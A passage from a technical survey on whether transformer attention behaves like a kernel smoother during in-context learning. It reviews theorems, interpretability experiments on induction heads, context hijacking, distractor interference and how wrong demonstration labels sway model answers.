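Other theorems describe heads whose bandwidth shrinks towards zero. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, train a single softmax layer to output the label of the demonstration closest to the test input. The labels are +1 or −1 and can be random, in which case one demonstration's label provides no information about its neighbours' labels. They prove that gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce the loss, raises the inverse temperature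 without limit and brings the loss to zero.

This agrees with the trade-off above. The target jumps from one demonstration to the next and the nearest label is always right, so averaging adds bias without removing any noise. Unlike Collins and colleagues, Li and colleagues prove that training reaches the best solution. Their proof holds the value matrix fixed and starts the head with a strong penalty on attending to the test input itself, but in their experiments, a layer with random starting weights also learned the rule.

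After a finite amount of training, the bandwidth is narrow but not zero. Li and colleagues show that the head still behaves like a nearest-neighbour rule on new kinds of prompts, provided that every demonstration with a different label is clearly farther away than the nearest one. The guarantee weakens when a near miss is almost as close as the true match. It also does not help when the near miss is the closest demonstration, because the nearest-neighbour rule itself then copies the wrong label.

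A majority vote among several neighbours would be safer. Suppose the refund message about the jacket is closest to the test input and two order-tracking messages come next. A vote among these three would give the right label. But Wu and Cao (2026), in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction...*, prove that a one-layer transformer cannot reliably compute such a vote in a single pass. For any fixed weights and any odd number of neighbours K from 3 to N − 2, where N is the number of demonstrations, some prompt produces the wrong answer, even if all the distances are clearly different.

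A vote gives the K nearest demonstrations equal weight and the rest none, whereas softmax weights depend on the gaps between scores. Under softmax, the nearest demonstration can outweigh the next two combined, or many more distant ones can together outweigh the nearest three.

The same layer can take the vote if it works in steps, as models do when they write out a chain of thought before answering. It proceeds as follows:

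1. The layer attends almost entirely to the nearest demonstration, adds that label to a running total and records the demonstration's position.
2. At the next step, the recorded position lowers that demonstration's score by about twice the inverse temperature. Dot products between vectors of length one range from −1 to 1, so this puts the used demonstration below every unused one.
3. The layer therefore retrieves the next nearest demonstration, and so on until it has added up K labels. The sign of the total is the majority label.

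Wu and Cao also prove that gradient descent finds this solution when training covers only the first step. The result shows that a very sharp head need not depend on a single example. However, the chain of thought in the proof consists of vectors that the layer feeds back to itself, with special position codes and a fixed value matrix. The proof does not imply that a language model's reasoning, which is written in words, counts neighbours.

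### Attention as a step of gradient descent

Softmax attention can also be described as a learning algorithm that runs on the demonstrations in the prompt. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) starts from a classifier that gives every label the same probability and improves it with one step of kernel gradient descent on the demonstrations. Each demonstration affects predictions for nearby inputs according to a Gaussian kernel. After the step, a label's score is the step size times the sum of the kernel weights of the demonstrations with that label.

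A softmax head can compute the same scores, except that it divides them by the total kernel weight of all demonstrations. This amounts to a smaller step when many demonstrations are close to the test input. Training sets the kernel width and a constant c that scales the step. Each label's score is c times its share of the attention weight, and a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

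This is still a kernel smoother, and the model still predicts the label with the largest share of the weight. The constant c affects only how confident the answer is. In the earlier example, where a head gave the refund label 73% of the weight and the tracking label 27%, a c of 10 would make the final odds for the refund label about 100 to 1. A near miss with a moderate lead in attention could therefore produce a very confident error.

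Dragutinović and colleagues tested the account on a synthetic task with five classes, where each input belongs to the class of the nearest of five hidden points on a sphere. A trained one-layer model with 100 demonstrations gave almost the same predictions as a gradient step with a well-chosen width and step constant. They also compared versions that lacked one of the two features:

| Version | Kernel width | Step size | Result |
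|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | learned | depends on the prompt | high accuracy, lowest loss |
| Kernel gradient step | chosen by search | fixed | about the same accuracy, higher loss because of less confident answers |
| Softmax attention with fixed width | fixed, not tuned | depends on the prompt | little benefit from the varying step |

The width therefore accounts for most of the accuracy in this task. Attention without softmax has no adjustable width and performed poorly where classes occupied small, dense regions. Even when the test input was an exact copy of a demonstration, many fairly close points with a different label could outweigh that demonstration.

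Some of the trained models learned the opposite strategy, attending to the demonstrations farthest from the test input and ruling out their labels. This was less common, but it means high attention to a demonstration does not always make its label more likely. The models had a single head and no other layers, so these results do not show how a full language model divides such work among its heads.

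### Changing the temperature after training

If a head's bandwidth does not fit the task in the prompt, an engineer can change the attention temperature without retraining the model. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, derive the best temperature for a simplified one-layer transformer that learns linear functions from its prompt. In the simplest case, with a temperature of 1 in training, the best temperature is about

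τ = a + (a·d + σ²/b) / l.

Here a is the variance of the test-time inputs and b is the variance of the linear functions' coefficients, both equal to 1 in training. Each input has d entries, σ² is the variance of the label noise, and l is the prompt length, counted as one token per demonstration plus one for the test input.

With 50 entries, a prompt length of 500 and almost no noise, the formula gives a best temperature of 1.1. Doubling the variance of the inputs raises it to 2.2, because the dot products spread out and a higher temperature compensates. Raising the noise variance to 25 instead increases it only to 1.15. In a prompt of length 50, the same noise raises the best temperature from 2.0 to 2.5, because there are fewer demonstrations to average it out.

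The direction of the noise effect matches the bias-variance trade-off, but the mechanism differs. Demir and Doğan replace softmax with an approximation that makes the error a quadratic function of 1/τ, as it would be if the temperature only scaled the prediction. The formula is therefore not a rule for how many near misses a bandwidth should let in.

They also tested this on the language model Llama-2-7B with science questions, where some of the demonstrations had wrong but related answers. Changing the temperature in all layers increased the share of exactly correct answers, and the best temperature rose with the share of wrong demonstrations. The formula does not apply to such a model, so they estimated a good temperature from the ratio of the variance of the attention scores to their mean.

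Near misses need a different diagnosis because their labels are correct. In the error formula, they add bias rather than noise, and widening the bandwidth usually increases that bias. Whether to raise or lower the temperature depends on whether the true match or a near miss ranks first, and an engineer cannot tell which from a drop in accuracy alone.

### How closely trained attention follows a Gaussian kernel

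The theorems about single heads assume the exponential form of attention and concern which bandwidth training selects. A model with several layers might not use its last layer as a smoother of the original inputs. *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the last layer can act as such a smoother and measures whether it does.

Shen and colleagues construct a five-layer transformer that computes a Gaussian kernel smoother exactly. The early layers compute the distance between the test input and each demonstration, and the last layer turns the distances into softmax weights. The data lie on a manifold, a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. For functions with a finite Lipschitz constant on a k-dimensional surface, they set the bandwidth to n^(−1/(k+2)), which depends on prompt length in the same way as in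 the rough calculation above. The rate depends on k, not on the number of entries in the input vectors. A moderate number of demonstrations could therefore suffice if messages differ in only a few independent ways.

They trained transformers on 50,000 smooth functions on an ordinary sphere and compared the last layer's attention scores with a Gaussian kernel of fixed bandwidth. The average correlation was 0.86 with 4 demonstrations, 0.75 with 8, 0.69 with 16 and 0.67 with 32. The 0.86 is weak evidence because four points often line up by chance, and the average p-value was 0.14. With 32 demonstrations the p-value fell to 0.03, but a correlation of 0.67 means the kernel accounts for less than half of the variation in the scores.

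These results support the premise that such models weight demonstrations by similarity. They are weaker evidence about the exact kernel, since any weight that falls steadily with distance would also correlate with a Gaussian. The construction differs from a language model in that its number of heads per layer grows with the prompt and only its last layer uses softmax.

Shen and colleagues also looked at one attention head in the last layer of GPT-2, an early language model, on five sentences. They sorted its attention scores from highest to lowest and got a declining curve that resembled a kernel. But scores sorted this way always decline, so the curve does not show that the head gave more weight to more similar tokens.

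### Fitting a line instead of taking an average

Narrowing the bandwidth reduces bias but makes the estimate noisier. Statisticians can reduce the bias without narrowing the bandwidth by fitting a line to the nearby cases instead of averaging them. Suppose the outputs at 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 20 and 30, and we want the output at 0. A weighted average falls between 10 and 30 whatever the bandwidth, while a line through the points gives 0. The bias from averaging is worst at the edge of the data, where all the neighbours lie on one side.

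Zuo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Linear Attention*, build this into an attention mechanism. For each query vector q, it finds the vector b and matrix W that minimise

Σ wᵢ ‖vᵢ − b − W(kᵢ − q)‖²,

plus a small penalty on large entries in W. It then outputs b, the height of the fitted line at the query vector. Ordinary softmax attention is the special case in which W is zero.

Zuo and colleagues prove that, for functions that are steep at the edge of the data, the squared error of a kernel smoother shrinks no faster than n^(−3/(d+3)), even at the best bandwidth. They also prove that the squared error of the local linear method shrinks at least as fast as n^(−4/(d+4)) for these functions. With ten dimensions, 100 times as much data reduces the first bound by a factor of 2.9 and the second by a factor of 3.7, so the gain from the local linear method is modest.

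In tests of single untrained layers on sequences whose segments each followed a different linear function, local linear attention became more accurate as it processed more of a segment, but softmax attention did not. In small trained models, local linear attention also had the lowest error at learning such functions from a prompt and the highest accuracy at recalling stored pairs.

The method helps less with near misses than with slopes. If demonstrations lie evenly around the test input, the fitted line adds no correction, and the output is the same weighted average as before. The method does help when demonstrations are unevenly spread. In the example with three times as many refund demonstrations on the far side of the boundary, fitting a line narrows the strip of wrong answers from 0.67 bandwidths to about 0.25.

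Ordinary transformers may be able to do something similar with several layers. Ching, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers*, prove that a transformer can approximate such local fits, including curved ones, by weighting the demonstrations with a kernel and then running gradient descent on them. With enough training sequences, its error shrinks at the best rate that any method can guarantee for functions of a given smoothness. A full transformer therefore need not have the same bias as a single head, although the theorem covers only smooth functions, not labels that change abruptly.

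Local linear attention also takes much more computation than softmax attention, because it must solve a system of equations for every query vector. Zuo and colleagues tested it only on synthetic tasks with small models, and did not establish whether it is useful for large language models.

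## Do large language models retrieve from their context by similarity?

The theorems about single heads don't settle whether a full language model answers by averaging over similar demonstrations. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, made an early attempt to show that it does. They proved that an ideal predictor of text would behave much like a kernel smoother, then looked for such a smoother inside GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model.

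### An ideal predictor that compares inputs

The theorem assumes that all training text comes from a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. Each task corresponds to a starting state. The prompt contains n independent demonstrations of one task, separated by a delimiter such as a line break. A Bayesian predictor computes each task's probability given the prompt, then averages the tasks' predictions, weighted by those probabilities.

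For an input x, let Tₓ be the matrix that describes how x changes the probabilities of the hidden states. Han and colleagues measure the similarity of two inputs by

K(x, x′) = vec(Tₓ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ vec(Tₓ′),

where vec writes a matrix as one long vector and Σ is the covariance of its entries across the training text. Two inputs are therefore similar if they have similar consequences for the text that follows, whatever their wording. As n grows, the Bayesian prediction for a test input x approaches the kernel average ΣyᵢK(x, xᵢ) / ΣK(x, xᵢ).

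The two need not ever agree exactly. One part of the error bound shrinks roughly as 1/√n, but another stays the same size however long the prompt is. That part depends on how far the task's text differs from the training text as a whole. The proof assumes that a delimiter always starts a fresh sequence and that the tasks are easy enough to tell apart. K is a plain dot product, so it can be negative, unlike a softmax weight.

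The theorem's main limitation is that it concerns an ideal predictor. It does not show that training produces such a predictor or that a transformer computes this average. Han and colleagues argue only that a single attention layer could compute the average once earlier layers had encoded the inputs.

### Single heads in GPT-J

For each of GPT-J's 448 attention heads, Han and colleagues took the highest attention weight within each demonstration when the model answered. They used these weights to average the demonstrations' labels, then compared the label with the most weight to the model's answer. On the sentiment of film reviews, the best head matched the model's answer 89.2% of the time and the correct label 86.4% of the time, though a table in the same paper gives 86.4% as the match with the model. On five other tasks, the best head for each task matched between 63% and 84% of the model's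 answers.

Picking the best of 448 heads inflates these figures somewhat, and agreement does not show that the model's answer depends on the head. Han and colleagues also built kernel smoothers from the heads' internal features. On a task with three possible answers, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the best smoother scored 97% while GPT-J itself scored 38%, close to guessing. The model's answers therefore mostly did not follow the information in that head.

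The results are more useful as evidence of what the heads match on. Smoothers that measured similarity with one of two general-purpose sentence encoders scored 50% and 52% on sentiment, no better than guessing. A smoother that used features from GPT-J's best head scored 79%, close to the model's own 80.5%. Attention also correlated, though not strongly, with how similarly GPT-J would continue two sentences if it saw each one alone, and the correlation was highest in the heads that best predicted its answers. Such a head would give little extra weight to a demonstration that resembled the test input only in wording.

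Han and colleagues note two facts that they cannot explain. Models are sensitive to the order of the demonstrations, but a kernel average is the same in any order. Models also often do well when the labels are random, as Min and colleagues reported, although an average of random labels is itself random. Han and colleagues suggest that models also use other cues in the text. Sensitivity to order is easier to accommodate, because a real key vector can encode position. The weight of a demonstration would then depend on position as well as on the two inputs.

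### Disabling the heads that match

Crosbie and Shutova provide the causal evidence that the GPT-J test lacks. To find induction heads, they repeated a string of 50 random tokens four times and measured how much each head attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. They disabled the top 1% of heads, as described earlier, and also the top 3%. As a control, they disabled random heads from the same layers. They tested Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304 heads.

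| Task | Model | Accuracy, intact | Without top 3% of induction heads | Without 3% of random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating letters, 10 demonstrations | Llama-3-8B | 91% | 52% | 80% |
| | InternLM2-20B | 88% | 73% | 84% |
| Word pairs, two classes, 10 demonstrations | Llama-3-8B | 99% | 69% | 98% |
| | InternLM2-20B | 96% | 89% | 96% |
| Word pairs, four classes, 20 demonstrations | Llama-3-8B | 78% | 41% | 71% |
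| | InternLM2-20B | 77% | 41% | 73% |

The word pairs are important because they test matching by similarity. In one version, a fruit followed by an animal had one nonsense label, and a piece of furniture followed by a profession had another. With two classes, the demonstrations never reused a word from the test input, so "mango monkey" could not appear if the test input was "mango shark". The model had to match on category, and heads that Crosbie and Shutova had selected for matching identical tokens helped it do so.

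Removing a head also removes any other function it has. Crosbie and Shutova therefore also ran an experiment that left the heads in place and only stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed something of the same category. With two classes of word pairs, accuracy fell to 82% in Llama-3-8B and 83% in InternLM2-20B. For InternLM2-20B, this was lower than the accuracy with the heads removed.

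Researchers measured how much ten demonstrations improved accuracy over none on ordinary language tasks. On a task that separates subjective from objective sentences, removing induction heads that made up 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads cut this benefit by 64%, compared with 12% for random heads. After induction heads were removed, the model did worse on film reviews with demonstrations than without them. The exception was a hate-speech data set, where removing induction heads had no more effect than removing random ones.

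These experiments show that the heads matter, but not that they work by looking up individual examples. Yin and Steinhardt found that few heads rank at the top for both induction and carrying a summary of the task, but that the heads that carry summaries also score fairly high on induction. Removing heads with high induction scores may therefore damage the task summary too. The word-pair tasks also did not include near misses. They show that models can match by category when wording gives no help, but not whether models still do so when similar wording favors an example from the wrong category.

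### How much a partial match counts

Matching is graded if an earlier passage that shares two tokens with the current text gets more weight than one that shares only the last token. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, work out what this implies for a two-layer induction circuit. The first layer copies the preceding k tokens into each position. The second compares them with the k most recent tokens and gives each earlier position the weight

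exp(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + βₖmₖ),

where mᵢ is 1 if the i-th most recent token matches and 0 if not. The prediction is the weighted average of the tokens that came next. This is a kernel smoother whose distance counts mismatches, and larger β values mean a narrower bandwidth. When they are very large, only exact matches count.

With k = 2 and both β values at 1, an exact match has weight 7.4 and a partial match, on one token, has weight 2.7. Three partial matches therefore outweigh one exact match, as in the earlier example with a temperature of 0.1.

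D'Angelo and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences in which each token depends on the preceding few. When contexts with the same recent tokens tended to have similar continuations, the models learned to use partial matches. In other sequences, contexts were unrelated, so a partial match carried no information. Models with a special token at the start of these sequences put some attention on that token instead, which pulls the prediction towards giving every token the same probability. An attention head that can do this does not have to follow a near miss when there is no better match.

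Large models also give longer matches more weight. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that in Mistral-7B, attention to a position more than doubles when the two tokens before it match the current text instead of only one, and rises further when three match. In some heads, going from one matching token to two increases attention about tenfold. If the increase were exactly twofold, three one-token matches would together receive more attention than a two-token match. If it were tenfold, it would take eleven. When only a single token matches, the heads still attend more to some of its earlier occurrences than to others, based on content beyond the immediately preceding words.

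### Heads that copy meanings

Heads can also differ in what they copy. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) searched four models with about seven billion parameters each for heads that copy whole words. Their prompts contained random tokens followed by a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing", and then the same random tokens again. An ordinary induction head makes only the next token more likely. They looked for heads that also made the word's second token more likely before the model had produced the first, and called these concept induction heads. When the model is about to copy a word, these heads tend to attend to the word's last token, where models usually store its meaning.

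They then gave the models ten words followed by the start of a parallel list, such as the English translations. Without the concept heads, Llama-2-7B got worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy text exactly. Without the ordinary induction heads, it could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense, and when asked to copy a sentence, it paraphrased instead.

These results are strong evidence that models copy by meaning, but weaker evidence that they search by meaning. In the waxwing prompts, an exact repeat of random tokens marked the place to look, and in the parallel lists, position in the list marked it. The word-pair experiments are therefore still better evidence that models match on category.

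### Changing a recalled fact

Mentioning something in a prompt can also change what a model retrieves from its weights. GPT-2 completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". If the prompt first states, correctly, that the tower is not in Chicago, the model answers "Chicago". Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) call this context hijacking in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* An instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2B gave the same wrong answer when the prompt also mentioned the Chicago river, and LLaMA-2-7B did so when the prompt repeated the sentence about the tower several times.

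Jiang and colleagues tested this on about 22,000 factual prompts. They opened each prompt with an instruction such as "Do not think of Guam", where Guam is a wrong answer, and repeated it up to five times. The more they repeated it, the more often the wrong answer became more probable than the right one. A related word could be enough. Mentioning "France", for example, made the wrong answer "French" more likely, so the models do more than copy words from the prompt. All the models are small by current standards, and the larger ones were harder to mislead.

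Jiang and colleagues explain the effect with a model of associative memory, in which partial clues bring back a stored item. In this model, each word has a list of yes-or-no properties, such as being French or being a capital. The words in a context share most of their properties with a hidden target word, and the task is to name the target.

They prove that a one-layer transformer can solve this task, given enough context, without any matching in its attention. The query and key matrices are zero, so the head averages all the words in the context with equal weight. The value matrix stores which words differ in exactly one property. A candidate's score is then the share of words in the context that differ from it in exactly one property.

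If six words in the context are neighbours of "Paris" in this sense and four are neighbours of "Chicago", Paris wins. Adding five more neighbours of Chicago makes Chicago win by nine to six, even if the added sentences deny that the tower is there.

Jiang and colleagues replaced the learned value matrix in trained one-layer transformers with the one from the proof, and the models lost little accuracy. Attention became selective when only words from the target's own cluster were informative, favouring words from the same cluster as the last word in the context. Context hijacking is therefore consistent with retrieval by similarity, but it isn't evidence that attention does the retrieving. In the simplest version, the value matrix holds all of the similarity, and training has fixed that matrix before the model sees the prompt.

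### Repetition without relevance

A word can also become a more likely answer simply because it appeared in the context, without any similarity. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put a single random word, such as "Promotion", before a question about the colour of mangoes, and that word became more likely as the answer. They call this effect contextual entrainment and found it in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. Words from the context typically started with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, and the context could raise it by a factor of 10 to 100. An induction head, by contrast, needs an earlier match for the current text before it promotes anything.

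Content still affects the size of the effect. The false statement that bananas are green on the inside raised "green" more than the true statement raised "white", and Niu and colleagues do not establish why.

They also searched Llama-3.1-8B for a small set of attention heads that produce the effect, and found 36 out of 1,024 for questions about capital cities. A statement about another country's capital raised that city's average rank among possible next tokens from 1,757 to 38. With the 36 heads switched off, the statement raised it only to 1,290. The correct capital ranked first throughout, so the statement did not change the model's answer.

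Switching these heads off lowered performance by only 0.2 to 3 percentage points on tasks such as spelling correction and translation from a few demonstrations. Entrainment and learning from demonstrations therefore seem to depend largely on different heads. But other kinds of question gave different, partly overlapping sets of heads, so the effect depends at least partly on the subject.

In tests of near-miss matching, repetition of a label in the prompt could also explain an error. An experimenter can control for this by making every label appear equally often, so that entrainment raises the probability of all of them without favouring any. If the model then wrongly gives the label of the most similar demonstration, repetition cannot explain the error. The sorting prompt controls for repetition because each of its two labels appears once.

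### Coherence illusions

Human readers also retrieve the wrong thing when an earlier phrase matches the current one. If John ate an apple and Mary ate a pear, a sentence that says John "again" had a pear can seem to make sense. Psycholinguists call this a coherence illusion. Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, tested for it in ten language models with short stories in Dutch. They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word. In one set of stories, the last sentence says that Megan again ate an apple, and the earlier text varies:

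| Megan ate | Megan did not eat | Surprisal at "apple" |
|---|---|---|
| a yellow apple | a green apple | lowest |
| a yellow apple | a green pear | second lowest |
| a yellow pear | a green apple | second highest |
| a yellow pear | a green pear | highest |

The last two stories are both incoherent because Megan had not eaten an apple before, but mentioning an irrelevant apple makes the final word less surprising. This effect alone does not require retrieval by similarity, since the fourth story mentions no apple and entrainment predicts the same difference. Takmaz and colleagues note the connection.

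Comparing the second and third stories is more informative because each mentions one apple. Repetition alone would make their surprisal about equal, but surprisal was lower when Megan had eaten the apple. The models were therefore partly sensitive to what makes "again" appropriate. Results were similar in another set of stories, where the distractor was something a different person had eaten. The order of the two events made no significant difference in the Dutch-only models, so these models were not just favouring the more recent mention.

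In stories with "too" instead of "again", however, the Dutch-only models were about equally surprised whether the single earlier mention was relevant or not, as repetition alone would predict.

Takmaz and colleagues also switched off the 25 heads in a Dutch GPT-2 model whose attention was distributed most differently between the third and fourth stories. Surprisal changed in every story except the one with no apple, so these heads seem to carry information about the earlier apple whether or not it is relevant.

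### Distractors that resemble the target

A more direct test keeps the length of a long prompt fixed and varies how closely the irrelevant material resembles the passage that contains the answer. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, start from a theorem about a single softmax. If the scores of N distractors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the highest score grows roughly as σ√(2 ln N). Going from 100 distractors to 10,000 raises it from about 3.0 to 4.3 standard deviations. Unless the score of the right passage rises at the same rate, a distractor's score will eventually exceed it. In Llama-3-8B, the highest attention scores among 20 to 100 distractors were 93% to 97% of the predicted value, although the scores did not follow a bell curve exactly.

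For their main comparison, Ghaffari and colleagues gave models 300 short records, one of which answered a question such as which castle belongs to Stannis Baratheon. They compared four kinds of distractor:

| The other 299 records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated notes | 100% | 100% |
| Other facts from the same fictional world | 100% | 100% |
| The castles of other characters, in the same sentence pattern | 89% | 97% |
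| The same pattern, with characters who share the surname | 100% | 98% |

Sharing the sentence pattern did some harm, while sharing a topic did none. The records in the last row did less harm even though they share both the pattern and the surname, which a simple similarity account doesn't easily explain. But the numbers are small. Claude Sonnet 4's 89% comes from four errors in 36 valid answers, and no other difference from the unrelated notes was statistically significant. GPT-4.1 answered mostly correctly in every condition and cited the correct record even when it erred, so its few errors came from using the record rather than finding it.

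The same paper also tested whether Gemma-3-4B, a small model, could find a secret code in a prompt with 50 other sentences. One decoy with the same wording and a different number reduced accuracy from 100% to 67%, two reduced it to 33% and five to 7%. This much larger effect is not evidence about near misses, because nothing in the prompt distinguished the real code from the decoys. Even a perfect reader could only guess, and would be right 50%, 33% and 17% of the time. The true near misses in this experiment were decoys with a distinguishing label, such as "backup code", and with those accuracy stayed at 100%.

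Near misses seem to do more harm when the model has to reason about what it finds. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) took the problems in 11 benchmarks and added either a random document or a misleading text written for the specific question. On average, the misleading texts hurt each of the seven models more than the random documents did. On a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 87% to 85% with a random document and to 37% with a misleading text.

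Other results from the same study are less clear. On competition mathematics, the misleading text harmed Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly less than the random document did. On the benchmark with several documents, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 80% to 69% with a random document and to 67% with a misleading one, so resemblance added almost nothing. A language model wrote the misleading texts from the questions, and they may also differ from random documents in how strongly they suggest a wrong answer, so the average effect cannot be attributed to similarity alone.

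*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) varies similarity more directly and also finds that its effect depends on the task. More similar distractors reduced accuracy from 88% to 80% on mathematics and from 52% to 21% on analogies, but raised it from 94% to 98% on a third task, which tests the use of context. A smoother with a fixed distance and bandwidth would predict this improvement only if the similar distractors contained something useful.

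### Why a smoother in one layer does not make the network a smoother

Repetition alone is enough to produce entrainment and most of the coherence illusion. Context hijacking also requires associations stored in the weights during training. Labeling the word pairs correctly takes more than repetition, because the model must either match their categories or extract a rule about them. The preference for the apple that Megan actually ate also takes more than repetition, and it shows that the model matched on a relevant feature, as it must to avoid near misses.

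Even an attention head that matches by similarity is only one step in a longer computation. In a kernel smoother with a fixed kernel, the ratio between two demonstrations' weights depends only on those two demonstrations and the test input. Adding a third demonstration reduces both weights but doesn't change their ratio.

In a transformer, the ratio can change because earlier layers compute each key vector from the text up to that point, and the query vector from the whole prompt. Suppose the sorting prompt opened with several messages about jackets, each with a different label. A smoother would include them in its average. A network could use them to determine that the garment does not affect the label, encode the later messages by intent, and so give the refund demonstration less weight than before. Each head would still be a smoother, but the distance it used would depend on the other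 demonstrations. Their order could also matter, because a message can only affect the encoding of those that come after it.

Later layers can also change the result. Models regularly produce answers that none of their demonstrations contain, which a smoother that averages labels cannot do. Gopher, for instance, correctly asked for three unknowns after seeing only dialogues with two. Other heads may contribute a summary of the task, or the prompt as a whole may shift the model's estimate of what kind of text it is continuing.

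An experimenter could test this by measuring how much each of two demonstrations with different labels affects the answer, then adding a third demonstration with yet another label and measuring again. If the whole model were a smoother, the ratio of the first two demonstrations' effects on the averaged label scores would stay the same.

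## When does a model follow a wrong label in its examples?

In 2022, Min and colleagues found that language models mostly still did well when the labels in their demonstrations were wrong, whereas a smoother that averages those labels should do badly. They tested six models, from GPT-2 Large with 774 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, on tasks where the model classifies a text or chooses among several answers. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations, picked at random from the training data. In one version, they replaced every label with one chosen at random from the possible labels, so about half the labels in a two-way task were wrong. On average, this lowered scores by 2.6 percentage points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

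Other changes usually did more harm. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points under the usual way of scoring answers. Demonstrations without labels were about as useful as no demonstrations, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show a model what the inputs look like, which labels are possible and what format to follow. In their view, the model already knows from training which label goes with which input.

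Some newer results are consistent with this. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) shuffled the labels of recordings in prompts for two audio models and concluded that the models mostly did not learn the link between recording and label. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a Mistral model was worse at detecting illicit promotions with 32 unlabelled examples than with none.

The averages have some large exceptions, though. GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences, and nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong. Min and colleagues also picked their demonstrations at random, so few would have resembled the test input closely enough to be near misses.

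At least three things can determine whether a model follows a wrong label:

| What drives the answer | What it predicts | What an experimenter can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness of inputs | A wrong label does more harm on a demonstration that resembles the test input | Which demonstration has the wrong label |
| Contents of the label set | The model chooses among the labels it has seen and favours frequent or recent ones, whatever the inputs | Which labels appear, how often and where |
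| Prior knowledge | A wrong label does less harm if the model knows the task and the usual meaning of the labels | Whether the labels are familiar words |

Only closeness of inputs is the mechanism behind near-miss matching. The other two can produce the same wrong answer without any retrieval by similarity.

### Wrong labels on close examples

Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Z-ICL*, repeated the random-label experiment on GPT-J and three sets of customer reviews, using demonstrations that resembled the test input. With randomly picked demonstrations, accuracy on one set was 84.4% with correct labels and 82.3% with random ones, and the difference was even smaller on the other two sets. Random labels reduced accuracy much more when the demonstrations were the nearest neighbours of each test review.

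One test review says that a music player may be cool but is not worth the price. The closest demonstration says, "This player is not worth any price." The model answered "great" when that demonstration was labeled "great" and "terrible" when it was labeled "terrible". Lyu and colleagues called this the copying effect.

A kernel smoother combined with some prior knowledge predicts this difference between close and distant demonstrations. Suppose a task has two equally common labels, with the right label for the test input counted as +1 and the wrong one as −1. The model adds the weighted average of the 16 demonstrations' labels to a fixed preference of 0.5 for the right label, which represents what it learned in training. It answers correctly if the sum is positive and picks a label at random if the sum is zero. The closest demonstration belongs to the same class as the test input, and the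 other 15, chosen at random, share the remaining weight equally.

| Weight of the closest demonstration | Errors with correct labels | Errors with random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16, like all the others | about 1% | about 2% |
| 1/2 | 0% | 25% |
| All of it | 0% | 50% |

When all demonstrations have equal weight, correct labels help little more than random ones, because the correct label of an unrelated review is as likely to be wrong for the test input as right. The labels mostly cancel out, and the model's prior knowledge determines its prediction. A model can therefore do well with random labels even if it partly works as a smoother, which Han and colleagues had found hard to explain. But when one close demonstration has half the weight, its label no longer cancels out.

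The comparison separates the effect of closeness from the effect of the label set's contents, because Lyu and colleagues assigned random labels in the same way to near and distant demonstrations. It does not identify the kernel, since any method that relies more on closer examples would produce the same result.

### An exact copy with the wrong label

Lyu and colleagues also included a demonstration identical to the test input, with either the right or the wrong label. They counted how often the model gave that label as its answer:

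| Label of the identical demonstration | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Wrong | 73.9% | 81.7% |

The figures for wrong labels are stronger evidence of copying than those for right labels, since the models often gave the right answer even without an identical demonstration. With ordinary demonstrations and correct labels, GPT-J misclassified about 16% of these reviews and GPT-NeoX about 15%. When one demonstration was identical to the test review but had the wrong label, the error rates rose to 74% and 82%.

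This result supports two premises behind near-miss matching, that models retrieve examples by similarity and that what they retrieve can outweigh what they learned in training. It does not show whether models match on the wrong features, because an identical input matches on every feature. Copying the label of an identical example may even be reasonable, since a user who labels a text in an unusual way may want the same label for that text again.

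The scoring method also complicates the comparison with an ordinary prompt. Lyu and colleagues used channel scoring here, which puts each label before its text and scores a label by the probability the model gives the test text after it. A demonstration with identical text therefore raises the score of the label it was paired with. In the sorting prompt, the model would instead match the text first and then copy the label.

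### How to reduce copying

Lyu and colleagues studied copying because they wanted to build demonstrations without any labelled data. Their method finds sentences similar to the test input in a large collection of text and gives them random labels. In its simplest form this backfired. On one set of customer reviews, GPT-J scored 62.1% with such demonstrations and 73.2% with none. Two changes raised its score to 80.1%:

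1. Instead of each similar sentence, the method uses the sentence next to it in the original text. That sentence usually has a similar topic and style but different content.
2. The demonstrations use synonyms of the labels. They might say "good" and "bad", for instance, while the model has to choose between "great" and "terrible".

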